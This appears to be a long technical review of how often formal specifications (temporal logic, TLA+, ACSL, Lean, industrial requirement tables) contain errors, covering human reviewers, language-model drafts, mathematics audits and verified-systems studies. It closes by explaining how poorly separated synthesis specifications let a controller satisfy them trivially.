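Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, against 50% for guessing. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. The groups were small, with 13 to 15 people in each after the researchers excluded eight who had given up. The five-point gap between the control group and the feedback group has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +16 points. A dramatic improvement is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is still possible, especially as participants had only one session to learn in.

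Without feedback, 34% of the plans participants drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so participants often misread the formula. But accuracy barely changed when the software caught such plans. This suggests that participants also struggled to think of a plan that satisfies the specification but loses. Someone can draw three winning plans for a bad specification and then approve it.

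One participant found a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it might fail to arrive in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate plans that only just satisfy the specification and show them to the reviewer. The second idea resembles the method from the LTL tutor's developers, in which people classify traces instead of formulas.

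The approval bias did not clearly recur, as a specification's validity had no significant effect on whether participants judged it correctly. They gave fewer than 500 answers, compared with 1,860 in the earlier experiment, so a moderate bias could have gone undetected. Having to produce a losing plan, or having one "invalid" option instead of two, may also have changed how people answered.

The improvement from 45% to 65% is smaller than it looks, because there were fewer wrong answers to choose from. Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess evenly among n options on the rest. Their accuracy is then

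k + (1 − k)/n.

If participants guessed evenly among the options whenever they did not know the answer, a score of 45% with three options means they knew about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two options means they knew 30%. These estimates are rough because the approval bias shows that participants did not guess evenly, but by either estimate they did not know most of the answers.

### Why a verdict is not an inspection

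Accuracy and detection rate are scored differently, so it is mostly a coincidence that the 65% accuracy is close to Panko's detection rates of about 60% for spreadsheets and 20% to 60% for a lone inspector of program code.

Someone inspecting a spreadsheet or program has to point at the faulty cell or line. Pointing at random in a spreadsheet of 50 cells finds almost nothing, so a 60% detection rate reflects real skill. In the gridworld, participants give a yes-or-no verdict, so one who tosses a coin "detects" half of the invalid specifications and rejects half of the valid ones. Detection rates for inspection usually leave out these false alarms, but they matter a great deal for yes-or-no verdicts.

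Suppose reviewers are right 65% of the time on valid and invalid specifications alike, which is consistent with the second experiment. Suppose also that they check 100 formulas and 25 are wrong, an error rate in the middle of the range estimated above for trained people formalising tricky sentences. They would approve about 9 of the 25 wrong formulas and 49 of the 75 correct ones, so about 15% of the approved formulas would be wrong, compared with 25% before the review. They would also reject about 26 correct formulas.

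Checking a specification also differs from inspecting code. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes how software companies inspect code. A team that already knows the program and its purpose examines about 100 statements, one at a time, in a session of at most about two hours, because longer sessions find fewer errors. A gridworld participant has to work out what the whole specification permits on a particular map, and the fault may lie in how two clauses combine, even if each looks sensible alone. In the example above, it is reasonable to require reaching the goal within 20 steps and to require avoiding red for 15 steps, but the second period is too short because it ends before the first.

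In another respect, the gridworld was easier than real review because participants had a complete definition of winning, so they always knew what the specification was supposed to achieve. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for vaguer intentions such as "complete the task safely", and they expect harder intentions to produce worse results. The specifications were also short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that each was no more than a paragraph of text, much less than in any real system. His team does not apply its percentages to the people who check real robots, which seems right because many participants were novices.

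Another limitation is that the researchers created the gridworld problems for the experiment, so the faults are not a sample of the mistakes that people make when they write STL. Spreadsheet studies that plant errors on purpose have the same problem, so Aurigemma and Panko gave people spreadsheets containing errors that students had made by accident. The inspectors did about as well as people in studies with planted errors, which suggests that planted errors are a reasonable substitute when people do the checking. They are a poor substitute when software does the checking, because the best tools in an earlier study flagged 80% or more of the planted errors, while the two tools that Aurigemma and Panko tried were almost useless on natural ones.

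The type of error probably matters more than whether someone planted it. Panko reports that spreadsheet inspectors catch most simple typing slips but far fewer omissions. The most common mistake in written LTL, the missing G, is an omission. It leaves a shorter formula that is legal and still reads like the English sentence, so reviewers are likely to miss it often. The evidence on omissions is mixed, though. In one experiment that Aurigemma and Panko summarise, 65 people with an average of almost seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found an omitted variable most often, 58% of the time, and some errors in lookup and counting formulas less than 10% of the time. Perhaps readers notice an omission when the surrounding material makes the missing piece obvious, as it may in a familiar calculation.

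### When a language model writes the draft

Review has become more important because people now write a smaller share of specifications. Roboticists use algorithms that learn STL formulas from examples of behaviour, and researchers widely use language models to draft specifications from English or program code. People then have to decide whether the draft is right. Two studies from 2026 show how often a draft can pass a tool's checks and still be wrong.

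Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 models on TLA+, a language that combines temporal logic with set theory. Amazon has used it since 2011 to check the design of its cloud services. The models received English comments from 26 published specifications and had to write each specification in full. A parser then checked the grammar, and a model checker, which explores every reachable state of a small version of the system, checked the behaviour. The five proprietary models, released in 2024 and 2025, got these results:

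| Model | Accepted by the parser | Passed the model checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 26 | 1 of 26 |

Together they produced 114 specifications that parsed, of which 15 passed the model checker. The 25 open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3, did worse. With the most successful prompting method, 25% of their attempts parsed and 8.6% passed the model checker.

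The other 99 of the 114 specifications are not necessarily unfaithful. When the open-weight models received the same kind of prompt, nearly all of the failures at the model-checking stage came from the set-up, such as missing modules or conflicting directories, and similar faults may explain some of the failures in the table. But a pass does not establish faithfulness, because a specification can satisfy the stated properties that the model checker tests and still describe a different system from the one in the English text. The study gives good evidence that correct grammar is a poor indicator of correct content, but it does not provide an error rate that a reviewer could use for planning.

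The other study, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It used 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 incorrect. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, all with extended reasoning switched off, received each program and its English requirement, but were not told whether the program was correct. The models then wrote a specification in ACSL, a language for stating what a C function must do, and a verifier called Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it.

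An incorrect program cannot meet a specification that faithfully describes the requirement. If the verifier succeeds on an incorrect program, the specification must therefore be wrong.

Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. A faithful specification requires the result to be one of the two numbers and at least as large as both, so verification fails. A specification that only requires the result to be one of the two numbers is too weak, so the faulty program passes. The program also passes if the specification copies the bug by requiring the result to equal the first number. Wang and colleagues call this last kind of specification "misled".

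| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Incorrect programs verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 | 13.5% |

A successful verification is less trustworthy than these fairly low shares suggest, because the models' specifications rarely verified even correct programs. Of the 500 correct programs, 126 were verified with GPT-5.5's specifications, 78 with DeepSeek-v4-pro's and 73 with GPT-5.4-mini's. In a batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, about 13% of the programs verified with GPT-5.5's specifications would be incorrect, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 39% for GPT-5.4-mini.

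Unfaithful specifications were much more common than false approvals, because many unfaithful specifications failed verification for some unrelated reason. Wang and colleagues ran each specification on test cases to check whether it was faithful. About 45% of those they could classify were unfaithful, and the figure was almost the same for all three models. This estimate is rough, because the method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 specifications and agreed only moderately with human judgement. Still, the similar figures suggest that GPT-5.5, which caused fewer false approvals, was little or no better at understanding the requirement.

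Of GPT-5.5's 33 false approvals, 27 came from misled specifications. A reviewer who checks such a specification against the program will find nothing wrong, because the specification copies the program's bug. Letting the models revise their drafts after seeing the verifier's output raised the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification only from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, these revisions slightly reduced the number of faithful specifications.

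In the same study, Wang and colleagues also had the models judge some of the programs by reasoning in plain English, without a formal specification. GPT-5.5 accepted 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the incorrect ones, so in an evenly mixed batch only about 7% of the accepted programs would be incorrect. On these programs, a machine-checked proof based on the model's own specification was weaker evidence of correctness than the model's informal judgment.

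The figures do not transfer directly to temporal logic. ACSL contracts describe single functions and need details about loops and memory that an LTL formula does not. Contest problems also have unusually clear requirements, so industrial specifications could well be harder.

### What a human writing rate can still say

When a model drafts the specification and a person only reviews it, the base rate in the formula for the residual rate is the model's error rate, and the person affects only the detection rate. The human error rates, 1% to 5% for spreadsheets and code and much higher for LTL, therefore can't predict the residual rate. The model's error rate has to be measured for each model and each specification language.

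The available numbers come from different languages and tasks, but combining them gives a rough sense of scale. If 45% of drafts are unfaithful and reviewers correctly judge 65% of faithful and unfaithful drafts alike, about 31% of the approved drafts are still wrong. That is near the top of the 15% to 35% range for trained people writing tricky LTL formulas without help. On these assumptions, a model with a human reviewer would do no better than a trained human writer. Better models could change this quickly, since the drafting error rate can fall much faster than people's ability to review improves.

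When a reviewer changes a specification, the error rate for humans writing specifications applies again. A reviewer who notices a missing G operator and rewrites the formula is writing temporal logic, and can make the usual mistakes.

The writing experiments also help predict which errors a reviewer will miss. Someone who believes that F picks out the first red state will write F(red ∧ XG ¬red) for "red is on in exactly one state", and will probably approve the same formula when a model proposes it. Detection should therefore be worst for the mistakes people make most often. If models have learned these mistakes from human-written formulas, the reviewer and the drafter will tend to make the same errors, and the residual error rate will be higher than an estimate that uses the average detection rate. The reading questions in the LTL studies are a better guide to this risk than the writing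 questions, and even the researchers got 15% of the reading questions wrong.

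## Audits of formal statements written by specialists

Participants in the temporal logic experiments had minutes or hours, small rewards and, in many cases, little training. Specialists who spend months on a few dozen formulas and check one another's work ought to make fewer errors. Mathematics is a good place to find out how many fewer, because mathematicians have written thousands of short, abstract statements in the formal language Lean, and several teams have since checked such statements for errors.

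### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A Lean statement is a declarative specification of what a proof must establish. It lists the objects the theorem is about, the hypotheses and the conclusion, often in fewer than ten lines. Most statements use terms defined in Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, so a short statement can depend on many definitions that its author did not write.

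*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that a proof assistant's core program, the kernel, certifies only that a proof's conclusion follows from its hypotheses. The kernel has no access to the textbook or paper from which the statement came, so people must check that the two match. Engineers call the kernel's check verification and the human one validation. For example, (a − b) + b = a holds in school algebra but not for all natural numbers a and b in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. There 2 − 3 is 0, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, and the general statement is false and cannot be proved. A different slip can make a statement easier than the intended one, and the kernel will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

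People who formalise mathematics call a translation error a misformalisation. Some also use the word for errors in the source text, which makes error counts harder to compare.

### Fifty theorems from a leading journal

The most direct test of specialist authorship is *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, October 2026). The dataset, AnnalsChallenge, contains formal statements of the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the Annals, one of the top journals of pure mathematics. A team of seven, six of them at Imperial College London, wrote every statement by hand over ten months. The team had expertise across several fields and earlier experience of Lean.

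They rated all 207 papers from the period from 1 to 5 for how hard the theorem was to state, and started with the easiest. A rating of 1 meant that Mathlib already had every definition the theorem needed. Of the 50 they formalised, 36 had a rating of 1 and only three had a rating above 2.

The team then reviewed each statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, disagreements with the paper and misreadings of it. When a paper's meaning was unclear, they asked its authors. After this review, they ran AI audits on each file, first with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors, test special cases and try to disprove the theorem. People checked everything the models reported.

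| Outcome of the AI audit | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 | 64% |
| Mistake by the formalisers | 11 | 22% |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 | 14% |

The 22% is a residual error rate, measured after human review had removed the errors it found. With only 50 statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 35%. Browning and colleagues do not report how many errors the human review caught, so the base error rate is unknown, but we can roughly estimate it with the formula from the first section. If their reviewers found between 20% and 60% of the errors, the range Panko's figures cover, then between 28% and 55% of the first drafts contained an error, which is high for specialists with plenty of time.

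The severity of the eleven mistakes is hard to judge because the paper lists the errors found in other people's theorems but not those in its own statements. The team fixed all eleven before release and knew of no others by October. By then, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those proofs are good evidence that the 40 statements are true, but weaker evidence that they are strong enough, since a statement that is too weak is easier to prove.

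### Why the eleven and the seven are different errors

In eleven cases the paper was right and the Lean statement departed from it. A careful reader could have found these translation errors by comparing the code with the paper.

In the other seven, the fault was in the paper. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials of degree n is false as printed for n = 2. A theorem about thresholds bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ = 1, so the bound fails there. *On a conjecture of Marton* leaves it implicit that a certain set is not empty. Browning and colleagues call nearly all of these slips trivial. Any expert would supply the missing assumption without noticing, but a formaliser who copies the printed theorem exactly produces a false statement.

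These seven resemble intent errors, so comparing the Lean statement with the printed theorem doesn't reveal them. The audit still found them because a theorem that lacks a necessary hypothesis is false, and a single counterexample can show this. No counterexample can expose the error in the case of the robot that touches its charging dock and then runs flat in a corridor, because "reach the dock and never enter a hazard" is neither true nor false.

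The error rate depends on the standard used. Measured against the printed text, 11 of the 50 statements (22%) were wrong. Another seven matched the text but reproduced its faults. The team's stated rule was to correct a faulty theorem to match its author's presumed intent, and by that standard 18 statements (36%) still needed work after human review.

The papers' slips are also rare evidence of how well specialists detect omissions. The appendix lists slips in nine of the 50 papers. Human reviewers had caught those in two papers, and the models caught the rest. Nine papers is a tiny sample, but the result fits Panko's finding that inspectors detect almost no omissions or mistaken requirements.

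### Counting fixes in Formal Conjectures

Browning and colleagues compare their experience to that of Formal Conjectures, a public repository run from Google DeepMind that collects Lean statements of open and solved problems. By 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 formalised statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, which is not necessarily the error rate.

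The ratio counts fixes rather than faulty statements, so it isn't an error rate. The statement of one problem about infinite graphs needed at least four separate fixes, while a single fix to a shared definition can repair many statements. The ratio also includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it would be zero for a repository that nobody had read.

The repository's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), reports 291 misformalisations fixed among 7,559 statements. That is 3.8%, within the 1% to 5% range for spreadsheets and code. However, 2,752 of the 7,559 are small test lemmas and basic facts about definitions, nearly all of which come with proofs. The rate for the same project is therefore 4% or 14%, depending on what counts as a statement and what counts as a fix.

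Firsching and colleagues got a better figure by auditing a fixed set of 100 statements. They combined the repository's later fixes with manual and language-model checks and found 14 unfaithful statements, which they treat as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The set included 43 of the small supporting statements. If those were all sound, about 25% of the other 57 were unfaithful, close to the rate in AnnalsChallenge.

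The classification of the 291 fixed errors is more informative than their number.

| Where the error arose | Fixed errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source in translation | 140 | A hypothesis in the source text is missing from the Lean statement |
| Misunderstanding Lean's types or operators | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the infinitely many zero coefficients above a polynomial's degree |
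| Misunderstanding Lean's grammar | 9 | A misplaced bracket moves "= ∞" inside a limit |
| Unstated conventions in the source | 23 | The source means "for all large N", but the Lean version covers every N from 1 up |
| Garbled retelling in the literature | 15 | "At most" in the original became "equal to" in a later source |
| A mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | An Erdős problem with a flaw in its original form |

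Translation accounts for 87% of these errors. In the AI audit of AnnalsChallenge, the error was in the paper in 7 of 18 cases. The two projects start from different sources, but I would not read 87% as the true share of translation errors. A list of *fixed* errors probably contains too few that involve unstated conventions, because noticing those takes a reader who knows the field, while a missing bracket is easy to spot once someone looks.

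### Two reviews of benchmark problems

AI developers test theorem-proving systems on sets of Lean problems, mostly from competitions and textbooks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of these benchmarks in June 2026 with software that looks for typical hazards, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. For each subtraction a − b of natural numbers, the software tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a, and reports a finding if it fails. It produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. For 398 of these findings, it also produced a certificate, a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong.

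Neither number is an error rate, and the audit warns against reading them that way. Several of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of one another, so the same faulty problem can count many times. Many findings are false alarms, because the missing condition is present in a form that the software does not recognise. The certificates undercount errors, because software cannot certify that a statement departs from an English sentence. Half of the certificates also come from one dataset, whose files assert 199 facts as axioms instead of proving them. The ratio of 398 to 10,318 is 3.9%, which matches Panko's average for spreadsheet cells only by coincidence.

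In one competition problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version omitted the hypothesis that the points are distinct. This made the statement false, because if all 997 points coincide, there is only one red point. The Lean version also paired each point with itself, which coloured the original points red and made 1,991 easier to reach, the opposite effect of the first error.

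One vacuous statement formalised a problem about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. To express "shortest", the formaliser required that no number smaller than N be a period of the word. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean every word has period zero. No word can meet the requirement, so the theorem was vacuously true, and a model proved it in a few lines without using the combinatorics. Requiring the smaller number to be greater than zero fixed the statement.

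Auditors also make mistakes. The audit's leading example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise on a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace that meets the null space of T only at zero and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim that the theorem needs it, but the theorem holds without it. Given the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space has both required properties. The Lean version differs from the textbook but is a true and more general theorem.

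Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, examined one of the five benchmarks by hand. MiniF2F consists of 488 problems, and researchers had used it for about four years by then. How many were defective depends on the standard:

- 16 (3%) were impossible to prove as written.
- A further 169 (35%) were simpler than the English problem, 81 of them excessively so.
- Over 300 (more than 60%) needed some change before the English and the Lean matched exactly.

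Ospanov and colleagues report that about 40% of the formal statements contain an error, which corresponds to the first two groups together. Some of the simplifications are mild. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version omitted the second part. In other cases, a term in the Lean version means something different from the term in the problem. A problem about the cube root of a number r used Mathlib's general power function, which does not return the cube root taught in school when r is negative, so the theorem was false for some negative numbers. A faulty labelling function similarly changes the meaning of a temporal formula.

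The surviving errors in miniF2F mostly made problems too easy, by 169 to 16. The way the benchmark is used may partly explain this. People eventually notice a statement that no prover can prove, and one team had already repaired five of these, but a proof of a statement that is too easy simply counts as a success. The same may happen with specifications. Engineers notice a requirement that no design can meet, but they can miss one that is too weak until the system does something they didn't want.

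Even the repaired benchmark is in doubt. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their software on both corrected versions and certified eight problems in each, including three counterexamples. Yet Ospanov and colleagues supply a formal proof for every corrected statement, and a proved statement cannot have a counterexample. Unless the two teams used different versions of the files or of Lean, one of them is wrong.

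Both reviews also contain evidence that AI auditors make mistakes. In one, an automated judge accepted 97% of translations by a model called Herald, while Lean experts accepted about 66%. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the known errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. The models that audited AnnalsChallenge are newer, and people checked their findings, which removes the false alarms but doesn't catch errors that the models missed.

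### Does specialist authorship lower the rate?

None of these audits compares specialists with beginners on the same theorems, so they cannot show how much expertise helps. It surely helps somewhat, since a beginner could not have written most of the AnnalsChallenge statements, and researchers in the LTL experiments made about 60% as many writing errors as students. But the benefit has limits, as about one statement in five was still wrong despite expert authors, months of work and a human review.

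The benchmarks are weaker evidence on this point because language models drafted many of their statements. People wrote the early statements in Formal Conjectures entirely by hand, but most recent contributors use AI tools. According to Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page, anyone may contribute, and the project relies on careful human review to catch inaccuracies. Its 14% figure therefore reflects specialist reviewing more than specialist writing.

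Part of the gap between 22% and the familiar 1% to 5% arises because the 22% is counted per statement, and a Lean statement involves many separate choices of type, quantifier, hypothesis and definition. If a typical statement involves 20 choices, each equally likely to be wrong, an error rate of about 1.2% per choice is enough for 22% of statements to contain an error. By that measure, the specialists look about as reliable as Panko's programmers, although the comparison slightly favors the specialists because reviewers had already checked their work.

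"Specialist" also covers two different skills. In Formal Conjectures, 112 errors came from Lean's grammar, types and operators, and these are the kind a good mathematician makes when new to Lean. A Lean expert who is new to the mathematics is prone to the kind that came from the source, of which there were 39. A team with both skills can expect fewer of each. But the largest group, the 140 misrepresentations, includes dropped hypotheses, wrong quantifiers and "and" in place of "or". Avoiding these takes attention more than knowledge, and experts have lapses of attention too. The missing G in temporal logic, which the researchers also left out, looks like the same kind of error.

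Expertise can even cause errors in the source. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how often authors rely on unwritten conventions that every expert in the area knows. Authors leave out that a set is measurable, or use "solution" of an equation without specifying which of several technical meanings applies. Specialists writing for other specialists have little reason to spell such things out. A safety engineer who writes "the arm must stop when a person is near" may likewise be relying on colleagues to know how near and how quickly.

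### What carries over to temporal specifications

Lean statements are harder to write than most temporal formulas. They draw on a huge library with unexpected conventions, such as subtraction that stops at zero, and some involve research-level mathematics. LTL has a handful of operators and far fewer such traps. For a short formula by an experienced author, 22% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the translation errors left after review.

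Other differences favour mathematics. The formalisers worked from refereed papers containing proofs and could consult the people who wrote them. Twelve mathematicians answered the AnnalsChallenge team's questions. Mathlib's reviewers had vetted every general definition the formalisers used, whereas a robotics project usually writes its own labelling function. Attempts to prove a wrong theorem also often expose the error. In Formal Conjectures, automated provers regularly attempt to prove and disprove the open statements, and when they succeed, the statement was usually wrong, so these results help auditors find faulty statements.

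Temporal formulas allow only a weak version of this test. Software like Dokhanchi's can catch a formula that is always true, never true or vacuous, but it can't distinguish other wrong formulas from right ones. For example, the robot's F goal ∧ G ¬hazard can pass all such checks even if it omits an intended requirement that the robot stay at the dock.

A safety requirement often has no settled source. The English sentence may summarise a meeting, or the engineer may write it at the same time as the formula, and the people affected may never have agreed on what they want. An audit like that of AnnalsChallenge could still find errors like the formalisers' eleven by comparing the formula with the sentence. To find counterparts of the other seven, the auditors would have to ask the people affected about cases that nobody had considered.

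## Errors reported in industrial specifications and verified systems

Engineers who specify a chip or an aircraft's software often learn of a mistake only when a tool reports it. Published accounts of such mistakes go back to the 1990s. Unlike classroom experiments, some cover specifications that real projects relied on. But most accounts include only the errors that one tool could find, and few give a clear total from which to calculate an error rate.

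### Vacuous formulas at IBM

The most quoted figure comes from hardware. In the late 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM added a vacuity check to a model checker that engineers used on chip designs. Their work is usually cited as finding that about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. The team was summarizing its experience, not reporting a count over a fixed set of formulas.

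A correct formula can pass vacuously. With G(request → F grant), the engineer may have typed the wrong signal name for the request, the model of the chip's surroundings may never send a request, or a fault in the design may suppress it. The formula is correct in the last two cases, so fewer than 20% of the formulas may have been wrong in this way. On the other hand, an engineer who wrote F grant where the chip needed a grant in the very next step would get an ordinary pass despite the error.

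*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the people verifying a system did not consider every vacuity a problem. Beer's team therefore seems to have gone too far in holding that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem somewhere. Several definitions of vacuity are in use, and a broad one will flag more harmless cases than a narrow one.

The IBM figure of 20% comes from first runs, before most of the debugging, so it is closer to a base error rate than to a residual one. It also falls within the 15% to 35% estimated above for trained people formalising tricky sentences, though the two figures count different errors and the agreement may be luck.

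### The A-7 requirements tables

The A-7 was a US Navy attack aircraft with a flight program of more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. Researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory wrote the program's requirements as tables in 1978 and published a corrected version in 1992. Heitmeyer and colleagues then ran software over the corrected version to look for contradictions and gaps (*Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, 1996).

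The tables are declarative. A condition table has rows of conditions, each of which determines a value, and a mode transition table shows which events move the system from one mode of operation to another. The software checked for coverage, which requires that at least one condition in a row is true in every situation, and disjointness, which requires that no two are true together. A row that turns a display on below 1,000 feet and off above 1,000 feet fails coverage, because it gives no value at exactly 1,000 feet. A row that turns the display on below 1,200 feet and off above 1,000 feet fails disjointness, because both conditions are true at 1,100 feet.

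The software reported 19 errors in the 36 condition tables, and 17 were real, all of them gaps in coverage. Nine arose because a variable called Slewing had three possible values and the tables gave the behaviour for only two. Four more came from tables that left out some submodes of a test mode. Three arose because a revision raised the number of steering phases from three to four without updating every table. The last was a pair of conditions about target range that did not cover all cases. The 17 errors may therefore come from about four misunderstandings, each repeated wherever the variable appeared.

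The software found 57 overlaps in the three mode transition tables, which had 700 rows. In one overlap, the aircraft is navigating in Inertial mode at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees when its Doppler signal comes up. If certain other conditions hold, one row sends the system to Airborne Alignment and another sends it to Doppler Inertial. Heitmeyer and colleagues warn that a few of the 57 are probably not errors, because the events involved may be impossible.

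These results have denominators, which is rare in this literature. The trouble is that they have several.

| Element | Number checked | Errors | Errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition table with at least one gap | 36 | 11 | 31 |
| Row of a condition table | 98 | 17 | 17 |
| Row of a mode transition table | 700 | 57 | 8 |
| Pair of rows that must not overlap | 4,319 | 57 | 1.3 |

Only the last figure falls within the 1% to 5% range for spreadsheets and code, but it is the least suitable for the comparison because it counts pairs of rows. Panko's rates count actions, and the action here is writing a single row, so 8% and 17% are the fairer figures. Both measure errors that remained after two teams had carefully reviewed the document, one made up of computer scientists from the laboratory and the other of the naval engineers who maintained the flight program.

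Heitmeyer and colleagues explain convincingly why the reviewers missed so much in the condition tables. A reader can spot two overlapping conditions by looking at the row, but to spot a gap the reader has to know every value a variable can take, which the document gave on other pages or, in several cases, not at all. This fits inspectors' poor record of finding omissions. It doesn't explain why the reviewers missed the 57 overlaps in the mode transition tables. The size of those tables seems the likelier reason, since one runs to more than 14 pages and a thorough reviewer would have had to compare thousands of pairs of rows. The software checked everything in about four minutes. A similar tool, applied to the requirements of the TCAS II collision-avoidance system for airliners, also found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

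The weapons table held 54 of the 57 overlaps, and many of these were already in the prose documents from which the tables were partly derived. These errors came from copying an ambiguous source faithfully, much as a Lean formaliser may copy a theorem with a missing hypothesis. Comparing the table with the prose would not have exposed them.

### Three formally verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree on their data even when messages get lost or machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which researchers had built with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The team reviewed the code and specifications by hand, tested the programs while deliberately disrupting networks and disks, and asked the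 developers about what it found.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Implementation of the distributed protocol | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. This is impressive, because they searched for more than eight months and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems are much larger, so the team rightly declines to compare the totals.

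One of the two specification bugs was in a small example program supplied with Chapar. In the example, a user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". The program was meant to check that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. It looked at the photo only after finding that the post said "Uploaded", but then tested whether the *post*, rather than the photo, was empty, so the test could never fail. Specialists wrote this vacuous check, and replacing one variable name fixed it.

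The other was an omission in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a system that adds 1 to a counter must recognise the duplicate or it will add 2. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. To show this, the team changed seven lines of the code so that it no longer removed duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and had not understood the consistency property to include handling duplicates, and they added a comment to the code. Whether this counts as an error depends on what users were entitled to expect, which the two groups disagreed about.

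The proportion of 2 in 16 also depends on what counts as a specification. Fonseca and colleagues include both the required properties and the assumptions about the environment. All 11 shim bugs involved a mismatch between what the verified code expected of the shim and what the shim did. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose packets, and one lost packet could permanently keep an update from a server. An engineer could blame either the assumption or the code that failed to meet it. If the assumption is at fault, up to 13 of the 16 bugs involve what the specification says or assumes. The shim's role is much like that of the labelling function in a robot's specification.

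These findings don't give an error rate per formula, because the study reports the size of the whole systems, from 20,000 to 54,000 lines each, but not how many separate properties their specifications contain. According to the study, the specification, shim and auxiliary tools typically total a few hundred lines, so bugs in these parts may be about as dense as in ordinary code. The more recent *finding bugs in raft implementations*, from Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, similarly calls formal specifications "rarely truly complete". It traces the bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, to the implementors' assumptions.

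Neither specification bug made the existing systems misbehave. A verified program violates a promised property only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has another that hides it. This redundancy exists because people write the code and the specification separately, so it disappears when software builds the system directly from the specification.

### Specifications that a system can satisfy by cheating

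In reactive synthesis, software constructs a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy a given specification. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, explain that specifications are harder to get right in synthesis than in verification because there is no existing system to compare them with. When engineers verify an existing system and find a trace that violates the formula, they can ask whether the system or the formula is at fault, and so improve both.

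Specifications for synthesis typically have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, then the system delivers its guarantees". Suppose a delivery robot has to pass through a door. Its designer assumes that the door opens again and again, and also that the door cannot open while the robot is leaning on it:

(GF open ∧ G(leaning → X ¬open)) → GF delivered.

The robot can satisfy this formula by leaning on the door forever. The door then never opens, so the first assumption is false and the robot no longer has to deliver anything. Researchers call such a specification non-well-separated. The robot can avoid the traces on which the assumptions hold and it has to deliver, but many such traces exist, so the formula is not vacuous in the ordinary sense.

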